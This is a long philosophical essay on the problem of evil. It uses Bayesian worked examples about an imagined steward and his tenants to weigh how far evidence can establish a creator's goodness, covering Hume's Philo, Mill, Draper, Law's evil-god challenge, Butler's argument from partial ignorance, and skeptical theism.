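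- General laws run the world, and nobody steps in when they do harm. One higher wave might have drowned Caesar and saved the liberty of Rome.
- Nature gives each creature barely enough powers to get by. Human beings would be far better off if they were merely more inclined to work.
- The machinery is imprecise, so that rain, which everything needs, comes in droughts and floods.

He says only that none of these features looks necessary, as far as we can judge. He doesn't claim to know that they were avoidable, which would be presumptuous.

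The first causes of the universe may be perfectly good, perfectly malicious, both good and malicious, or neither. Philo thinks that a mixture of good and bad in the world can't prove perfect goodness or perfect malice. If good and evil powers were fighting over the world, he would expect to see signs of the struggle, but the laws of nature are steady and uniform. He concludes that by far the most probable possibility is that the first causes are neither good nor malicious, and care no more about good and ill than about heat and cold.

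His reason for rejecting the mixed character is the weakest part of his argument. Uniform laws are evidence against two gods at war, but not against a single maker who is partly kind and partly cruel, or who cares about living things and about something else as well. If a steward ran an estate by fixed rules that forgave debts in the spring and closed the mill in winter, the regularity of the rules wouldn't show that he had no feelings about the tenants.

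### Mill's limited designer

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill took up the possibility that Philo had passed over. In his posthumous *Three Essays on Religion* (1874), he argued that contrivance is evidence of limited power. A watchmaker uses springs and wheels because he can't make the hands go round by wanting them to. A being who could do anything would not need means. So if Paley's examples show there is a designer, they also show that he had difficulties to overcome. A reviewer in *The Spectator* that October thought this was the book's most characteristic idea, and summed it up as the claim that any creator must be greatly limited in power, or morally imperfect, or both.

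Mill thought the evidence showed only that a creator probably exists, and that the evidence for the creator's benevolence was weaker. He saw some reason to believe that the creator cares about the pleasure of his creatures, but none to believe that he cares about nothing else, since the creator's other purposes often seem to come first.

Mill's God is hard to predict because we don't know the limits of his power or what his priorities are. Some people argue that a good God would not give us a longing for eternal life and then disappoint it. Mill replies that God may not have been able to satisfy it without giving up something more important, or may have had other priorities. All we know is that he either could not or would not give us everything we wish for.

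Mill's account fits a mixed world easily, perhaps too easily, because it leaves open both how much the designer can do and how much he cares. The same amount of suffering might come from a devoted maker with little power or a half-hearted one with a great deal. Philo argued against the first possibility, saying that such a maker should have made fewer animals and equipped them better, as a prudent builder doesn't start a house he can't afford to finish. His argument gives some support to Mill's view that benevolence was only one aim among several. But it assumes that making fewer animals would have left more resources for each, which is another belief about the maker's means.

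### Draper's comparison

The American philosopher Paul Draper made Philo's argument into an explicit comparison of likelihoods in *Pain and Pleasure* (1989). He compares theism with what he calls the hypothesis of indifference. This states that neither the nature nor the condition of sentient beings on earth results from benevolent or malevolent actions by nonhuman persons. It could be true because the creator doesn't care or because there is no creator. The evidence, O, is everything we have observed, or learned from other people's observations, about humans and animals feeling pain and pleasure. Draper claims that

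P(O | indifference) is much greater than P(O | theism)

His argument is about where pain and pleasure occur, especially how they are connected with survival and reproduction, and not just about how much suffering there is. He considers biologically useful pain and pleasure in moral agents and in other sentient creatures, as well as pain and pleasure with no known biological use.

Most parts of an organism, such as hearts and claws, contribute to its survival or reproduction. If nobody arranged things for our good or ill, we should expect pain and pleasure to do the same, and to a large extent they do. Touching a flame hurts, and eating is pleasant. A good God would have a reason to treat pain and pleasure differently from hearts and claws, because pain is bad and pleasure good in themselves. He would permit pain only where he had a moral reason for it, and there is no obvious reason why the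 morally justified pains should be the biologically useful ones.

Useless pain fits the same pattern. Someone trapped in a burning building feels the pain that would have made him pull his hand away from a stove, although now it can't help him. We should expect this from a mechanism that works well enough on the whole and can't switch itself off, but much less from someone watching over him.

Defenders of theism usually reply by proposing a reason that God might have. Perhaps people need real dangers if they are to become brave and compassionate, or if their choices are to matter. Call the proposed reason R. Draper answers that R has to be probable as well as possible, because the likelihood on theism is an average:

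P(O | theism) = P(O | theism and R) × P(R | theism) + P(O | theism and not R) × P(not R | theism)

This has the same form as the tenants' average over whether the steward had a survey done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that O has a probability of 0.5 on indifference, 0.5 on theism if God has reason R, and 0.01 on theism if he doesn't. If R has a probability of 0.1 given theism, the average is 0.059, and O favours indifference by about 8.5 to 1. Reducing that to 2 to 1 would require R to have a probability of about 0.5 given theism. The figure of 0.5 for O given R would also be too high unless R explained the actual pattern, including the pain of animals that have no character to build.

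Skeptical theists reply that we can't judge how probable God's reasons are. Perrine argues this against a similar comparison in *Skeptical Theism and Morriston’s Humean Argument from Evil*. A theist can also accept the comparison but say that other evidence outweighs it. Draper allows for this, since he claims only that the pattern of pain and pleasure is a good reason to reject theism if the rest of the evidence is evenly balanced.

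### The evil god

In *The Evil-God Challenge* (2010), the British philosopher Stephen Law draws on the fact that few people have ever believed in a perfectly malicious creator. He asks us to imagine a god who is all-powerful, all-knowing and completely evil. Most of us would reject this god at once because the world contains far too much love, beauty and laughter. Law then asks why suffering doesn't rule out a good god just as decisively.

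The usual defences of a good god can be adapted to defend an evil one. If a good god gives us free will so that we can choose to do right, an evil god might give it to us so that we can choose to do wrong, which is worse than doing harm as puppets. If a good god allows pain because courage and sympathy depend on it, an evil god might allow affection because grief depends on it. And if a good god's reasons are beyond us, so are an evil god's. Paley came close to this argument when he admitted that a maker who wanted his creatures to be miserable would still have to keep them alive.

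Law claims that the two hypotheses are about equally reasonable, and challenges believers in a good god to show why theirs is much more reasonable. People have tried in several ways.

Some argue that an evil god is impossible. On an old view, evil is only the absence of good, as blindness is the absence of sight, so nothing could be supremely evil. Law answers that even if someone proved an evil god impossible, the good in the world would already be enough reason to reject him. We would still need to know why the evil in the world is not enough reason to reject a good god.

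Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher of religion, has a more promising argument. He thinks anyone who recognises an action as good has a reason to do it. Human beings often fail to act on such reasons because they are ignorant or give in to temptation. An all-knowing, perfectly free being would have neither problem, so it would always do what it had most reason to do, and would be good. If so, we don't have to assume goodness separately from power and knowledge, and a good god is a simpler hypothesis than an evil one.

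This argument infers the agent's ends from its method rather than from what it has made. It works only if knowing that something is good is enough to make a rational being care about it. If a being could fully understand that cruelty is wrong and not care, then knowledge and freedom don't guarantee goodness. Philosophers still disagree about whether such a being is possible.

Others appeal to the balance of good and bad. Paley thought that happiness outweighed misery "by a vast excess", and Cleanthes counted a hundred enjoyments for each vexation. If they are right, the world is closer to what a good god would want than to what an evil one would. But it is very hard to add up the feelings of every animal that has ever lived, including the millions of young that die soon after hatching. Even if happiness does outweigh misery, that may show only that a good god fits the world better than an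 evil one, while both fit it much worse than indifference does.

Swinburne's argument and the claim that an evil god is impossible would break the symmetry by changing the prior probabilities. Both may give us good reasons to believe a god would be benevolent, but those reasons don't come from anything we have found in the world.

### Evidence that would tell the characters apart

Returning to the steward makes it easier to see what would separate the four characters. A mixed steward cares about the tenants but also about other things, which may include hurting some of them.

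| Steward's character | Benefits to tenants that serve no other end | Harms to tenants that serve no other end | When the tenants' welfare conflicts with another end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly good | Many | None | Gives up the other end unless more good depends on it |
| Perfectly malicious | None, except to prepare a worse harm | Many | Chooses whatever hurts them most |
| Mixed | Some | Perhaps some | Depends on how much is at stake on each side |
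| Indifferent | Only by accident | Only by accident | Pursues the other end, however minor |

We can't judge the steward's character from his drains, since any steward who wants rent will dig them. Planting cherry trees beside the school, on ground the estate could never let, and telling nobody would be more informative, because someone who wanted money or popularity would have no reason to do it. Similarly, if he filled in the well of a tenant who had always paid on time, it would be hard to find any end for it except harm. Paley was looking for this kind of evidence with the peach. The weakness of this approach is that we have to rule out the other ends, and we may not have thought of them all.

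Sacrifices help us judge an agent's character because an indifferent agent won't give up anything for someone else's sake. If the steward pays out of his own wages for carts to take the tenants' grain to another mill, he is probably not indifferent. He could still be malicious, just as a swindler pays his first investors well in order to rob later ones, but the more he spends, the more he would have to steal later to profit. We also have to know that the expense was a real sacrifice, since fifty pounds matters less to a steward with a private fortune. A being with unlimited power sacrifices nothing by giving, so we can't use generosity in nature to judge an all-powerful maker in this way, although we might learn something from it about Mill's maker, whose power is limited.

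Conflicts between ends are the most informative, because they show what an agent will sacrifice. In a dry summer, there may be enough water for the tenants' wells or the ornamental lake, but not both. If the steward lets the lake dry up, he cares more about the tenants than the view. If a brewery then offers to buy the water, the price at which he agrees to sell roughly measures how much he values their welfare. But these inferences hold only if he knew that the lake and the wells drew on the same spring. If he didn't, he may have filled the lake without meaning to choose between them.

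## Butler's argument that partial ignorance leaves the proof standing

The tenants can't tell what letting the lake fill meant until they know what the steward knew about the spring. Joseph Butler thought we are nearly always in a similar position with God. We see what happens, but we seldom know what else depended on it or what the alternatives were. He thought we could still know that God is just.

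Butler wrote the *Analogy* for deists, who believed that an intelligent being had made the world but rejected Christian revelation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler's Moral Philosophy*, he relied only on premises they shared with him. So he takes a designer for granted, and what he calls the proof of religion is meant to establish that designer's character. It is meant to show that God governs morally, rewarding the good and punishing the wicked, so that everyone will in the end get what they deserve. Paley, by contrast, looked for a God who wants his creatures to be happy. On Butler's view, then, the suffering that needs explaining is mainly undeserved.

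### A scheme with parts we can't see

*Of the Government of God, Considered as a Scheme or Constitution*, the seventh chapter of the book's first part, starts from a limit of Butler's method. Comparing religion with the course of nature can make religious claims credible as matters of fact, but that something happens doesn't show that it is wise or good. An objection to God's justice therefore needs another kind of answer, which the comparison can only suggest.

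Butler suggests that the world is a scheme whose parts fit each other and the whole as the parts of a civil constitution do. Individuals depend on others of their species, and species depend on other species. Every event has causes and consequences that reach further than anyone can trace. Things that seem trivial turn out to be necessary for things of great importance, so for all we know, anything may be necessary for anything else. If God also governs morally, that government is probably a scheme of the same sort. God may have settled how long the wicked prosper, when justice comes and who carries it out, all with a view to the whole. Butler thinks we cannot judge this scheme because we see only a small part of it.

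Butler answers the objection that God could easily have prevented evil by stepping in whenever it threatened, or could have done without a scheme and simply performed one just act after another. He replies that even if this were true, it would show only that the government of the world could have been better, and it might still be just and good. He adds that nobody knows enough about what is possible to say that it is true. Many suppositions sound possible but contradict themselves. For example, the idea of a largest prime number doesn't sound absurd, and it takes a proof to show that there can't be one.

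The reply that a government can be good without being the best possible is weak when the ruler has unlimited power. If God could have spared a child a painful illness without losing anything else of value, it seems too mild to say only that his government could have been better. So Butler has to rely mostly on our ignorance of what was possible.

Butler also argues that ignorance answers an objection to providence only if the act in question may be connected with things we can't see, or if we don't know what was practicable. If we saw injustice in an act that had no connection with any other, our ignorance of the rest of providence would be irrelevant. Similarly, if a tenant sees the steward kick a dog for lying in the sun, it is no defence that the tenant has never read the estate accounts. The tenant's ignorance does matter when the steward closes a mill, because the closure could easily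 be connected with the river, the grain stores or the safety of the millhands.

### Unpleasant means and general laws

Butler then describes two features of nature that should make us slower to object. One is that unpleasant means often lead to ends good enough to outweigh them. We learn this from experience, and we also find that some means achieve ends we would have expected them to prevent. He says many men would have died if they had not had gout or a fever. Similarly, he argues, God has given us great power to hurt each other and has made us liable to vice, and both may do more good than harm overall, even if they seem to do the reverse.

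Butler calls it absurd and wicked to conclude from this that we do the world a service by behaving badly. It may be better for God to let a murderer act than to restrain him by force, but it would be better still if the murderer had chosen not to kill. Similarly, a disease can be a remedy, but it would be mad to say that sickness is better than health.

The other feature is that nature runs on general laws. We get almost everything we enjoy by doing what we expect to work, as a farmer sows because sown seed has come up before, and we could not form such expectations without regular laws. Perhaps no set of general laws could prevent every irregularity, as no civil code can. God might keep the laws and step in when they did harm, but Butler thinks people would then become idle and careless, and would no longer know what to expect from their own actions. Because everything is connected, each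 intervention would also have distant effects that we can't guess. Butler calls the suggestion that God could correct those effects with further interventions "talking quite at random, and in the dark."

The worry about idleness applies only to interventions people would come to rely on. Philo imagines a higher wave that might have drowned Caesar. Nobody would have recognised that wave as an intervention, so it would not have made anyone lazy. Butler can object to hidden interventions like this only by appealing to their unknown distant effects.

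### Total and partial ignorance

Butler next raises an objection to his own argument. Someone might say that we ought to judge religion by what we know and treat what we don't know as nothing. Or they might say that if unknown connections and impossibilities can answer objections to religion, they can equally be used against the proof of it.

Butler gives four answers. The best known is that total ignorance of a subject rules out both proof and objections, but partial ignorance does not. We may be convinced that a person has a certain character, and so will pursue certain ends, without knowing the best way to achieve them. If the person then does something that seems to work against those ends, our ignorance of the means may answer the objection without weakening our reason for thinking he has those ends. Someone who has known a surgeon for thirty years won't doubt her kindness because she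 does something baffling during an operation.

We can check this answer with the steward. Suppose a tenant considers only two hypotheses, that the steward is kind and that he is grasping, and starts by thinking them equally probable. The prior odds are then 1 to 1. The tenant thinks a kind steward would forgive the debts with probability 0.9 and a grasping one with probability 0.1. He thinks a kind steward would close the mill with probability 0.1 and a grasping one with probability 0.6. (These are new invented numbers, for a different pair of hypotheses from the earlier ones.) He treats the two acts as independent given the steward's character, so he can multiply the likelihood ratios:

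(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.1 / 0.6) = 9 × 1/6 = 1.5

The odds that the steward is kind are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The forgiven debts alone would have given odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, so the closed mill lowers the probability by 30 percentage points.

But the tenant chose 0.1 for the mill by considering only the reasons he could see. Suppose he now allows a probability of 0.8 that a kind steward had some unseen reason to close it, such as a cracked shaft. With such a reason, a kind steward would close the mill with probability 0.5. Without one, the figure is still 0.1. The average is

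P(closure | kind) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

and the odds become

9 × (0.42 / 0.6) = 6.3

The probability that the steward is kind has risen to about 86% because the tenant no longer assumes that he would have seen any good reason for the closure. He has learned nothing new about what the steward did. The closure now counts against the steward by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 6, while the debts still count in the steward's favor by a factor of 9.

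Not knowing the steward's reasons can weaken the closure as an objection to the steward's kindness, but it can't make the closure evidence of kindness. Even if the tenant were certain that a kind steward had a hidden reason, the probability of closure would be 0.5 under a kind steward and 0.6 under a greedy one. The odds of kindness would then be 7.5 to 1, still below the 9 to 1 that the debts gave by themselves. The proof of kindness has to come from other evidence, and without the debts the tenant would think the steward slightly more likely to be greedy than kind.

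The hidden reason also has to be one that would move a kind steward more than a grasping one. A grasping steward might close a mill with a cracked shaft to avoid paying for a wrecked mill. Suppose he too has such a reason with probability 0.8, and would then close the mill with probability 0.9. The probability that a grasping steward closes the mill rises from 0.6 to 0.84, and the odds that the steward is kind fall from 6.3:1 to 4.5:1.

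### What the calculation assumes

The tenant recalculated the figure for the mill and left the figures for the debts alone. To see what allowed him to do that, we can write out the probability of both acts together, averaged over what the steward's unseen reasons might have been:

P(debts and closure | kind) = sum over reasons of P(debts | kind, reason) × P(closure | kind, reason) × P(reason | kind)

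If a kind steward would forgive the debts with probability 0.9 whatever the reason for the closure, and a grasping one with probability 0.1, we can take P(debts | character, reason) outside the sum over reasons and average only the probability of the closure. Butler's answer therefore works only if the evidence for the end does not depend on the unknown means. If a hidden reason could also explain the forgiven debts, the tenant has to average over such reasons there too. Modern skeptical theists face the same difficulty.

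Butler's example makes this condition in his answer easy to miss, because it starts with a person whose character we already know. We know the surgeon from thirty years of dinners and holidays, so our knowledge of his character doesn't depend on understanding surgery. By contrast, the tenants know the steward only from what he does with the estate.

### Duty when the proof is doubtful

In his second answer, Butler supposes for the sake of argument that ignorance does make the proof doubtful. Our moral obligations would still be certain, he says, because they come directly from our own judgment, and we can't go against it without condemning ourselves. Prudence would also give us a reason to be good, since it would be foolish to risk being wicked as long as virtue and vice might credibly have the consequences that religion teaches.

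In *Upon the Ignorance of Man*, the last of the *Fifteen Sermons* he published in 1726, Butler makes a similar point about a man who has to travel at night. The man may wish for daylight, but it would be ridiculous for him to refuse a small light because it isn't the sun. Butler held that merely probable evidence can oblige us to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that if we have nothing further to go on, we ought to take a course that is more likely to be good than either its opposite or doing nothing.

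This may be good advice. A tenant who can't decide whether the steward is kind or grasping should still pay what he owes and keep his gates shut. But doing so won't help him find out what the steward is like.

The advice also depends on where conscience gets its authority. The encyclopedia reports that Stephen Darwall and Terence Penelhum think Butler's account of human nature works only if God made us for a purpose, while Ralph Wedgwood and Terence Irwin think it works without that assumption. If Darwall and Penelhum are right, doubts about God's purposes could extend to the duties that Butler says would survive them. Butler's statement that obligations arise immediately from our own minds fits Wedgwood and Irwin's reading better.

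### Right and wrong appearances

Butler's third answer is that the objections and the proof rely on different kinds of reasoning. An objector argues that God can't be permitting wickedness for the sake of justice, because permitting it seems to work against justice. But we have often found that parts of a scheme serve ends they seemed to obstruct, so this way of arguing is unreliable. Butler says the proof of religion doesn't depend on this kind of reasoning, so the same experience doesn't count against it. In effect, he is claiming that his evidence meets the condition about unknown means.

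Butler refers here to his sermons, and the one on ignorance has a fuller argument. He imagines someone looking at a small part of a complicated work whose parts all serve some general design. Some of what this person sees looks right to him and some looks wrong. He would think that the wrong-looking parts would probably stop looking wrong if he could see how they served the design, but he would have no reason to expect the right-looking parts to start looking wrong. The pillars of a building look beautiful, and finding out that they also hold it up still leaves us reason to think that the architect intended the beauty. Butler concludes that the designer probably intended the right-looking parts to look right, and that there is no such probability that he intended the others to look wrong.

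Butler's argument is convincing about pillars, because a pillar is just as beautiful whatever it holds up. But whether an act is kind often depends on its purpose. A farmer who feeds his geese looks kind until we learn that he plans to kill them for Christmas.

Butler also says we can't suspect anyone of designing irregularity and disorder. That is usually true of architects, although the designer of a maze sets out to confuse people. But when we are asking whether a ruler is just, we can't begin by assuming he would never intend the injustices we see.

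### Ignorance that experience supports

Butler's last answer is that his argument rests on experience rather than bare ignorance. Experience has taught us that we judge badly in cases like these, because we don't know what is possible or how things are connected. So when we allow for unknown connections, we are judging by what we know. An objector who reasons as if there were no such connections is ignoring some of his own experience.

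The tenant's calculation shows how much Butler needs this answer. Suppose the tenant has no grounds for expecting a hidden reason but can't rule one out, so he gives it a probability of 0.01. The likelihood of closure given kindness is then 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.104, and the odds rise only from 1.5 to 1.56. To justify a probability like 0.8, he needs evidence that hidden reasons are common.

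Such evidence could exist. Suppose the steward once ordered men to flood the lower meadows in January, and the tenants thought he was mad or spiteful until the water kept the frost off and the grass came up weeks early. After a few such surprises, they would reasonably expect some of his other strange orders to have a purpose.

Butler's evidence about the world is weaker than this. He shows that we sometimes misjudge what leads to what, but not how often apparent evils turn out to be useful. To estimate that, he would also have to count the evils, such as smallpox, that people came to understand well and still found harmful. Butler sometimes says his conclusion has "great credibility" and sometimes only that it is "not at all incredible". The tenant's calculation gives very different results depending on which of these claims Butler can support.

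The comparison with nature has another limit. When the meadow came up green, the tenants learned something about the steward's reasons, because he had ordered the flooding and presumably knew what it would do. When a fever saves a man's life, we learn that fevers can be useful, but not that God sent this one for that purpose, unless we already have some reason to think he arranges such things. A hidden benefit may make an act less bad without being the reason for it, as when the steward closes a mill without knowing it is dangerous.

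The sermon offers a different reason to expect that we wouldn't see God's purposes. Butler suggests that this life is a kind of school where we learn patience and submission through difficulties, and that trouble understanding God may be part of the training. If so, a good God might deliberately hide his reasons. This would raise the chance that a good reason exists and we can't see it, but only for someone who already thinks a good ruler would probably train people this way. A tenant whose children are hungry may doubt that a kind steward would leave the closure unexplained to improve the tenant's character.

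### Rewards and punishments

Philo denied that we have strong enough grounds to keep believing in a good maker once we see so much evil. Butler thinks he has such grounds, and his argument about partial ignorance is only as strong as those grounds.

In *The Analogy of Religion to the Constitution and Course of Nature*, Butler begins with the fact that pleasure and pain follow our actions in ways we can usually foresee. Going too near a fire hurts, which teaches us to keep away. He thinks God is punishing us here just as truly as if a voice from heaven had threatened us with the pain and then inflicted it. Magistrates whose laws enforced themselves would still be governing, and so would a God who arranged the laws of nature once and never interfered again.

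We can see how pain keeps people away from fires, so this evidence doesn't depend on unknown means. But we can infer very little about character from it. In *Of the Moral Government of God*, Butler admits that even the most tyrannical ruler may reward and punish people for what they do. A moral ruler has to reward them for being good and punish them for being wicked. A steward who fines tenants for leaving gates open is governing them, but we can't tell from the fines whether he is kind or grasping.

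Some of what Butler observes about natural punishments even counts against perfect justice. The punishments are often much greater than the pleasure that led to them, and they may come suddenly, long after people have forgotten what they did. Foolishness in youth can ruin the rest of someone's life. Inattention often has consequences as dreadful as those of deliberate misconduct. Butler mentions these facts to show that severe punishment after death would be consistent with what we already see. But a just judge would distinguish between carelessness and malice, so Butler has to explain the cases where they are punished alike by reasons that we can't see.

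### Virtue and vice "as such"

Butler's more direct evidence concerns how good and bad people fare. He believes that virtue on the whole makes people happier than vice, even in this life, but he admits that pleasures and pains are hard to add up exactly and that happiness and misery often seem to have little to do with merit. In *Of the Moral Government of God*, he therefore mostly avoids comparing total happiness and instead considers what people gain or suffer because an action is right or wrong.

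A thief enjoys stolen money for what it buys, and he would enjoy it as much if he had earned it. But he feels remorse only if he thinks he has done wrong, and his neighbours' contempt is also a response to the wrong. People resent an injury more than an equally harmful accident, and parents punish lying simply because it is lying. Butler concludes that vice "as such" is often punished and never rewarded, while virtue "as such" is often rewarded and never punished. Persecutors may punish good people, but not because their actions benefit society.

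If Butler is right, the number of rich scoundrels doesn't matter, because nobody grew rich from wickedness for its own sake. The evidence also doesn't seem to depend on the hidden reasons he needs elsewhere, since people would presumably feel remorse whether or not earthquakes serve some good purpose.

We also have to ask how probable this evidence would be if the ruler were not just. A ruler who cared only about orderly and productive subjects would also want them to hate theft and lying. A grasping steward might well pay a schoolmaster to teach honesty, because honest tenants pay their rent. The lessons, like the drains, would then be about as probable on either hypothesis. Butler could rule this out if he knew that God had no further use for our consciences, but that would require knowing more about God's means than he says anyone can.

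### Tendencies and hindrances

Butler also argues that virtue tends to produce more good than it actually does. He compares it with reason, which lets human beings rule over stronger animals only if they have enough time and numbers and can work together. If a few people landed on an island full of wild beasts, the beasts might kill them all before they could use this advantage. Virtue likewise strengthens a society by uniting its members and directing them to the public good. A perfectly virtuous kingdom that lasted for many ages would gradually come to govern the world. In this life, good people can't unite like that, partly because life is too short and partly because they can't be sure of each other's characters. Butler calls such obstacles accidental and thinks a future life may remove them, while virtue's tendency to produce good, which belongs to its nature, will remain.

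Butler asks anyone who thinks this unimportant to imagine that vice had these tendencies instead. If that discovery would have made a just God less probable, then by the rules of probability, finding that it isn't so must make a just God at least a little more probable.

To infer the tendency's completion from the tendency itself, we have to know enough about God's plan to say that the tendency belongs to it and the obstacles don't. But the obstacles, such as short lives and secret characters, are as much part of the constitution of nature as the strength of a united people. In *Of the Government of God, Considered as a Scheme or Constitution*, Butler says that anything may be a necessary condition of anything else. So for all we know, the obstacles are necessary and permanent. Suppose the tenants find a channel that would double their crops if the steward opened the sluice at the top. The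 steward keeps the sluice closed, and they don't know why, so they can't conclude that he means to double the crops and that the closed sluice is an accident. This part of Butler's evidence depends on unknown means, so it fails the condition.

### Conscience as a message

Butler says the argument from the course of nature only confirms his main proof, which he assumes his readers already know. He gives a version of that proof in chapter VI, while answering people who believe everything happens by necessity.

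Butler argues that God has given us a moral faculty that approves of some actions as deserving reward, disapproves of others as deserving punishment, and claims the authority to direct us. Giving such a guide to creatures who can recognise where it came from amounts to giving them a command, with an implied promise if they obey and a threat if they don't. We also know that God governs by rewards and punishments, so by making us see some actions as deserving reward and others as deserving punishment, he has told us whom he will reward and whom he will punish.

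Butler stresses that he isn't arguing that God will act justly because it seems fitting to us that he should. He is arguing from what God has told us. The difference matters, because he can't consistently say that we are poor judges of how God should act and then base the proof on our judgment of how God should act. (An argument in chapter III comes closer to doing this, when he says that distributive justice seems to us a more natural rule for God to follow than any other.)

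This comes closer to meeting the condition than any of Butler's other evidence. Suppose the steward writes to every tenant that those who look after their land will have their leases renewed. The tenants can learn his intention from the letter without understanding how he runs the estate. If he then closes the mill, that doesn't change what he wrote.

The letter's recipients have to trust its sender, though, and truthfulness is part of the character they are trying to establish. A grasping steward who wanted the fences mended for nothing might send the same letter. Butler replies that God has no interests that could compete with ours, so veracity and justice must be the natural rule of his government. This would remove the usual motives for lying. But it is a claim about what God wants and how he chooses, and conscience can't establish it, because we have to accept it before we can rely on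 conscience as a promise. The deists may have been willing to grant it. A reader who thinks conscience came from upbringing or natural selection won't agree that it is a promise from anyone.

As outside support, Butler says that people in all ages and countries have believed at least part of this system of religion, and that, according to the oldest traditions, God revealed it. But if everyone has the same moral faculty, and that faculty suggests these beliefs, we should expect people to agree. Their agreement is then not independent evidence, and it adds little to the evidence of the faculty itself.

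Even a truthful message might not tell us enough. In the chapter on rewards and punishments, Butler allows that the whole end for which God made and governs the world may be as far beyond us as colours are beyond a blind man. If so, God may reward virtue as a means to something else. But the argument from partial ignorance assumes that the reward of virtue is the end of God's government and that we are ignorant only of the means. The steward may sincerely intend to renew the leases of good tenants and still turn them all out when the owner decides to flood the valley for a reservoir. The tenants were right about one of his ends but didn't know which others he would give priority.

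## Whether the same ignorance also destroys the favourable evidence

The tenants who lost their farms to the reservoir misjudged the steward because they didn't know what else he wanted. If they can be that wrong about his plans, they may wonder why they should trust the signs of his kindness more than the signs against it. For Hume's Philo, the answer depends on how they came to believe he was kind.

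Suppose two families move to the estate in the week the mill closes. The first has a cousin who worked beside the steward for twenty years and swears that he is kind, so they start with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of his being kind. The second has never heard of him and starts with even odds. Both families think a kind steward would close the mill with probability 0.1 and a grasping one with probability 0.6. After the closure, the first family is still 94% sure that he is kind, while the second family's confidence has fallen from 50% to 14%.

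The families differ as Philo's two observers do in Part XI of the *Dialogues*. One observer has solid grounds for believing in a good maker before he sees the world, while the other has to infer the maker's goodness from the world itself. Philo adds that telling the second observer how little he knows doesn't help, because the more we insist on his ignorance, the more he should suspect that the subject is beyond him. Philo is willing to grant that evil is compatible with a perfectly good God. But a hypothesis can be compatible with the evidence and still make that evidence very improbable, and the second family could say the same about the steward.

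Butler's reader is in a position between those of the two families. He has evidence of God's justice, as the tenants have evidence in the forgiven debts, but his evidence comes from the same government whose workings he can't follow. So it matters whether hidden reasons could explain the debts as easily as they explain the mill.

### Skeptical theism

Philosophers who take Butler's side today often defend *skeptical theism*, the view that we cannot infer that God lacks a good reason for allowing an evil just because we fail to see one. Despite the name, an atheist can accept the view too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* traces its revival to a 1984 paper by Stephen Wykstra, a critic of an argument William Rowe published in 1979.

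Rowe considered a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. The fawn didn't choose badly, and it has no moral character for suffering to improve. We can't find any good that would justify God in allowing this, and Rowe inferred that there probably isn't one. But a good God would permit such suffering only if some greater good required it, or if preventing it would have led to something worse, so Rowe concluded that there is probably no God. Wykstra called the step from "we see no reason" to "there is none" a *noseeum inference*, after a biting insect too small to see.

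Wykstra replied that "I see no X" supports "there is no X" only when we would probably have noticed an X if there had been one. If a doctor drops a needle on the floor, looks it over and says it has no bacteria on it, we shouldn't believe him, because the needle would look the same either way. Wykstra thought we are no better placed to see God's reasons than an infant is to see its parents' plans.

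Rowe used the comparison with parents against skeptical theists. A loving parent may put a child through a painful operation that the child can't understand, and will stay by the bed. But many people suffer without any sense that God is there. Skeptical theists answer that God may have an unseen reason for his silence too.

The encyclopedia also describes a counterexample to Wykstra's condition. If a nursery reports that a child has slept at every nap time for three months, we may reasonably infer that he is asleep today. But if he were awake today, the record would be the same. Wykstra and Timothy Perrine therefore restated the condition in terms of probability. On their version, evidence can move us from doubt to belief only if it would be less than 50% probable if the belief were false.

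A failure to see a reason can fall short of that standard and still be some evidence. Suppose that if God had a reason for an evil, we would find it one time in twenty. Our failure to find it then has a probability of 0.95 if God exists and 1 if he doesn't, so it counts against God by a factor of only about 1.05. But a hundred independent failures would count against him by a factor of about 169. Perrine and Wykstra deny that the failures add up like this. The first few count against a God who usually explains himself. Once only a God who seldom does is left, we should expect more evils we can't explain. The same kind of dependence kept the tenants from multiplying the ratios for the mill's two closures. It limits how much the failures count against God, but a God who seldom explains himself had only part of the prior probability that God exists.

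Rowe later argued instead that because none of the goods we know of would justify the fawn's suffering, probably no good at all would. Michael Bergmann objected that this generalises from a sample, and a gardener who has grown only habaneros can't generalise about all hot peppers. He argued that we have no good reason to think any of three samples is representative: the possible goods we know of, the possible evils we know of, and the connections we know of between goods and the permission of evils. He didn't claim to know that the samples are unrepresentative.

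The last of these corresponds to Butler's ignorance of means. The other two go further, because if we may not know most of what is good, we may not know most of what a good God would want. Bergmann's principles therefore give more reason to doubt the favourable evidence than Butler's partial ignorance does.

### The debts reconsidered

When the tenant assumed a probability of 0.8 that a kind steward had an unseen reason to close the mill, the odds of kindness rose from 1.5:1 to 6.3:1. He still assumed that a grasping steward would forgive the debts with a probability of only 0.1. But a grasping steward might also have unseen reasons to forgive them. Perhaps a canal company has offered a high price for the estate, provided every farm is let, so he wants nobody to leave before the sale.

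Suppose the tenant gives some such plan the same probability, 0.8, and thinks that a grasping steward with a plan would forgive the debts with probability 0.7. Without a plan, the figure is still 0.1. The average is

P(debts | grasping) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58

and the odds that the steward is kind become

(0.9 / 0.58) × (0.42 / 0.6) ≈ 1.1

The probability of kindness is now about 52%, almost exactly where the tenant started. He is less confident than he was before he thought about hidden reasons at all, when the figure was 60%. The result depends on how likely he thinks the hidden plan is:

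| Probability of a hidden plan, given grasping | Likelihood of forgiving the debts on grasping | Final odds that the steward is kind | Probability of kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 6.3 to 1 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 3.9 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |

Butler needs the tenant to be in one of the top rows. To justify being there, the tenant needs a reason to think that harmful-looking acts often conceal kindness while kind-looking acts seldom conceal greed. The flooded meadow gives him some support, since an order that looked spiteful turned out well for him. But it also shows that the steward plans further ahead than the tenants can follow, and a greedy man can use foresight as well as a kind one. A record of surprises in both directions would help most. If nine puzzling orders out of ten had turned out well for the tenants, and only one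 apparent favour in ten had turned out badly, he could reasonably treat the mill and the debts differently.

Butler gave examples from only one side of such a record, like the fever that saves a man's life. An example from the other side is lead, which makes sour wine taste sweet but slowly poisons the people who drink it.

### What we would expect God to make

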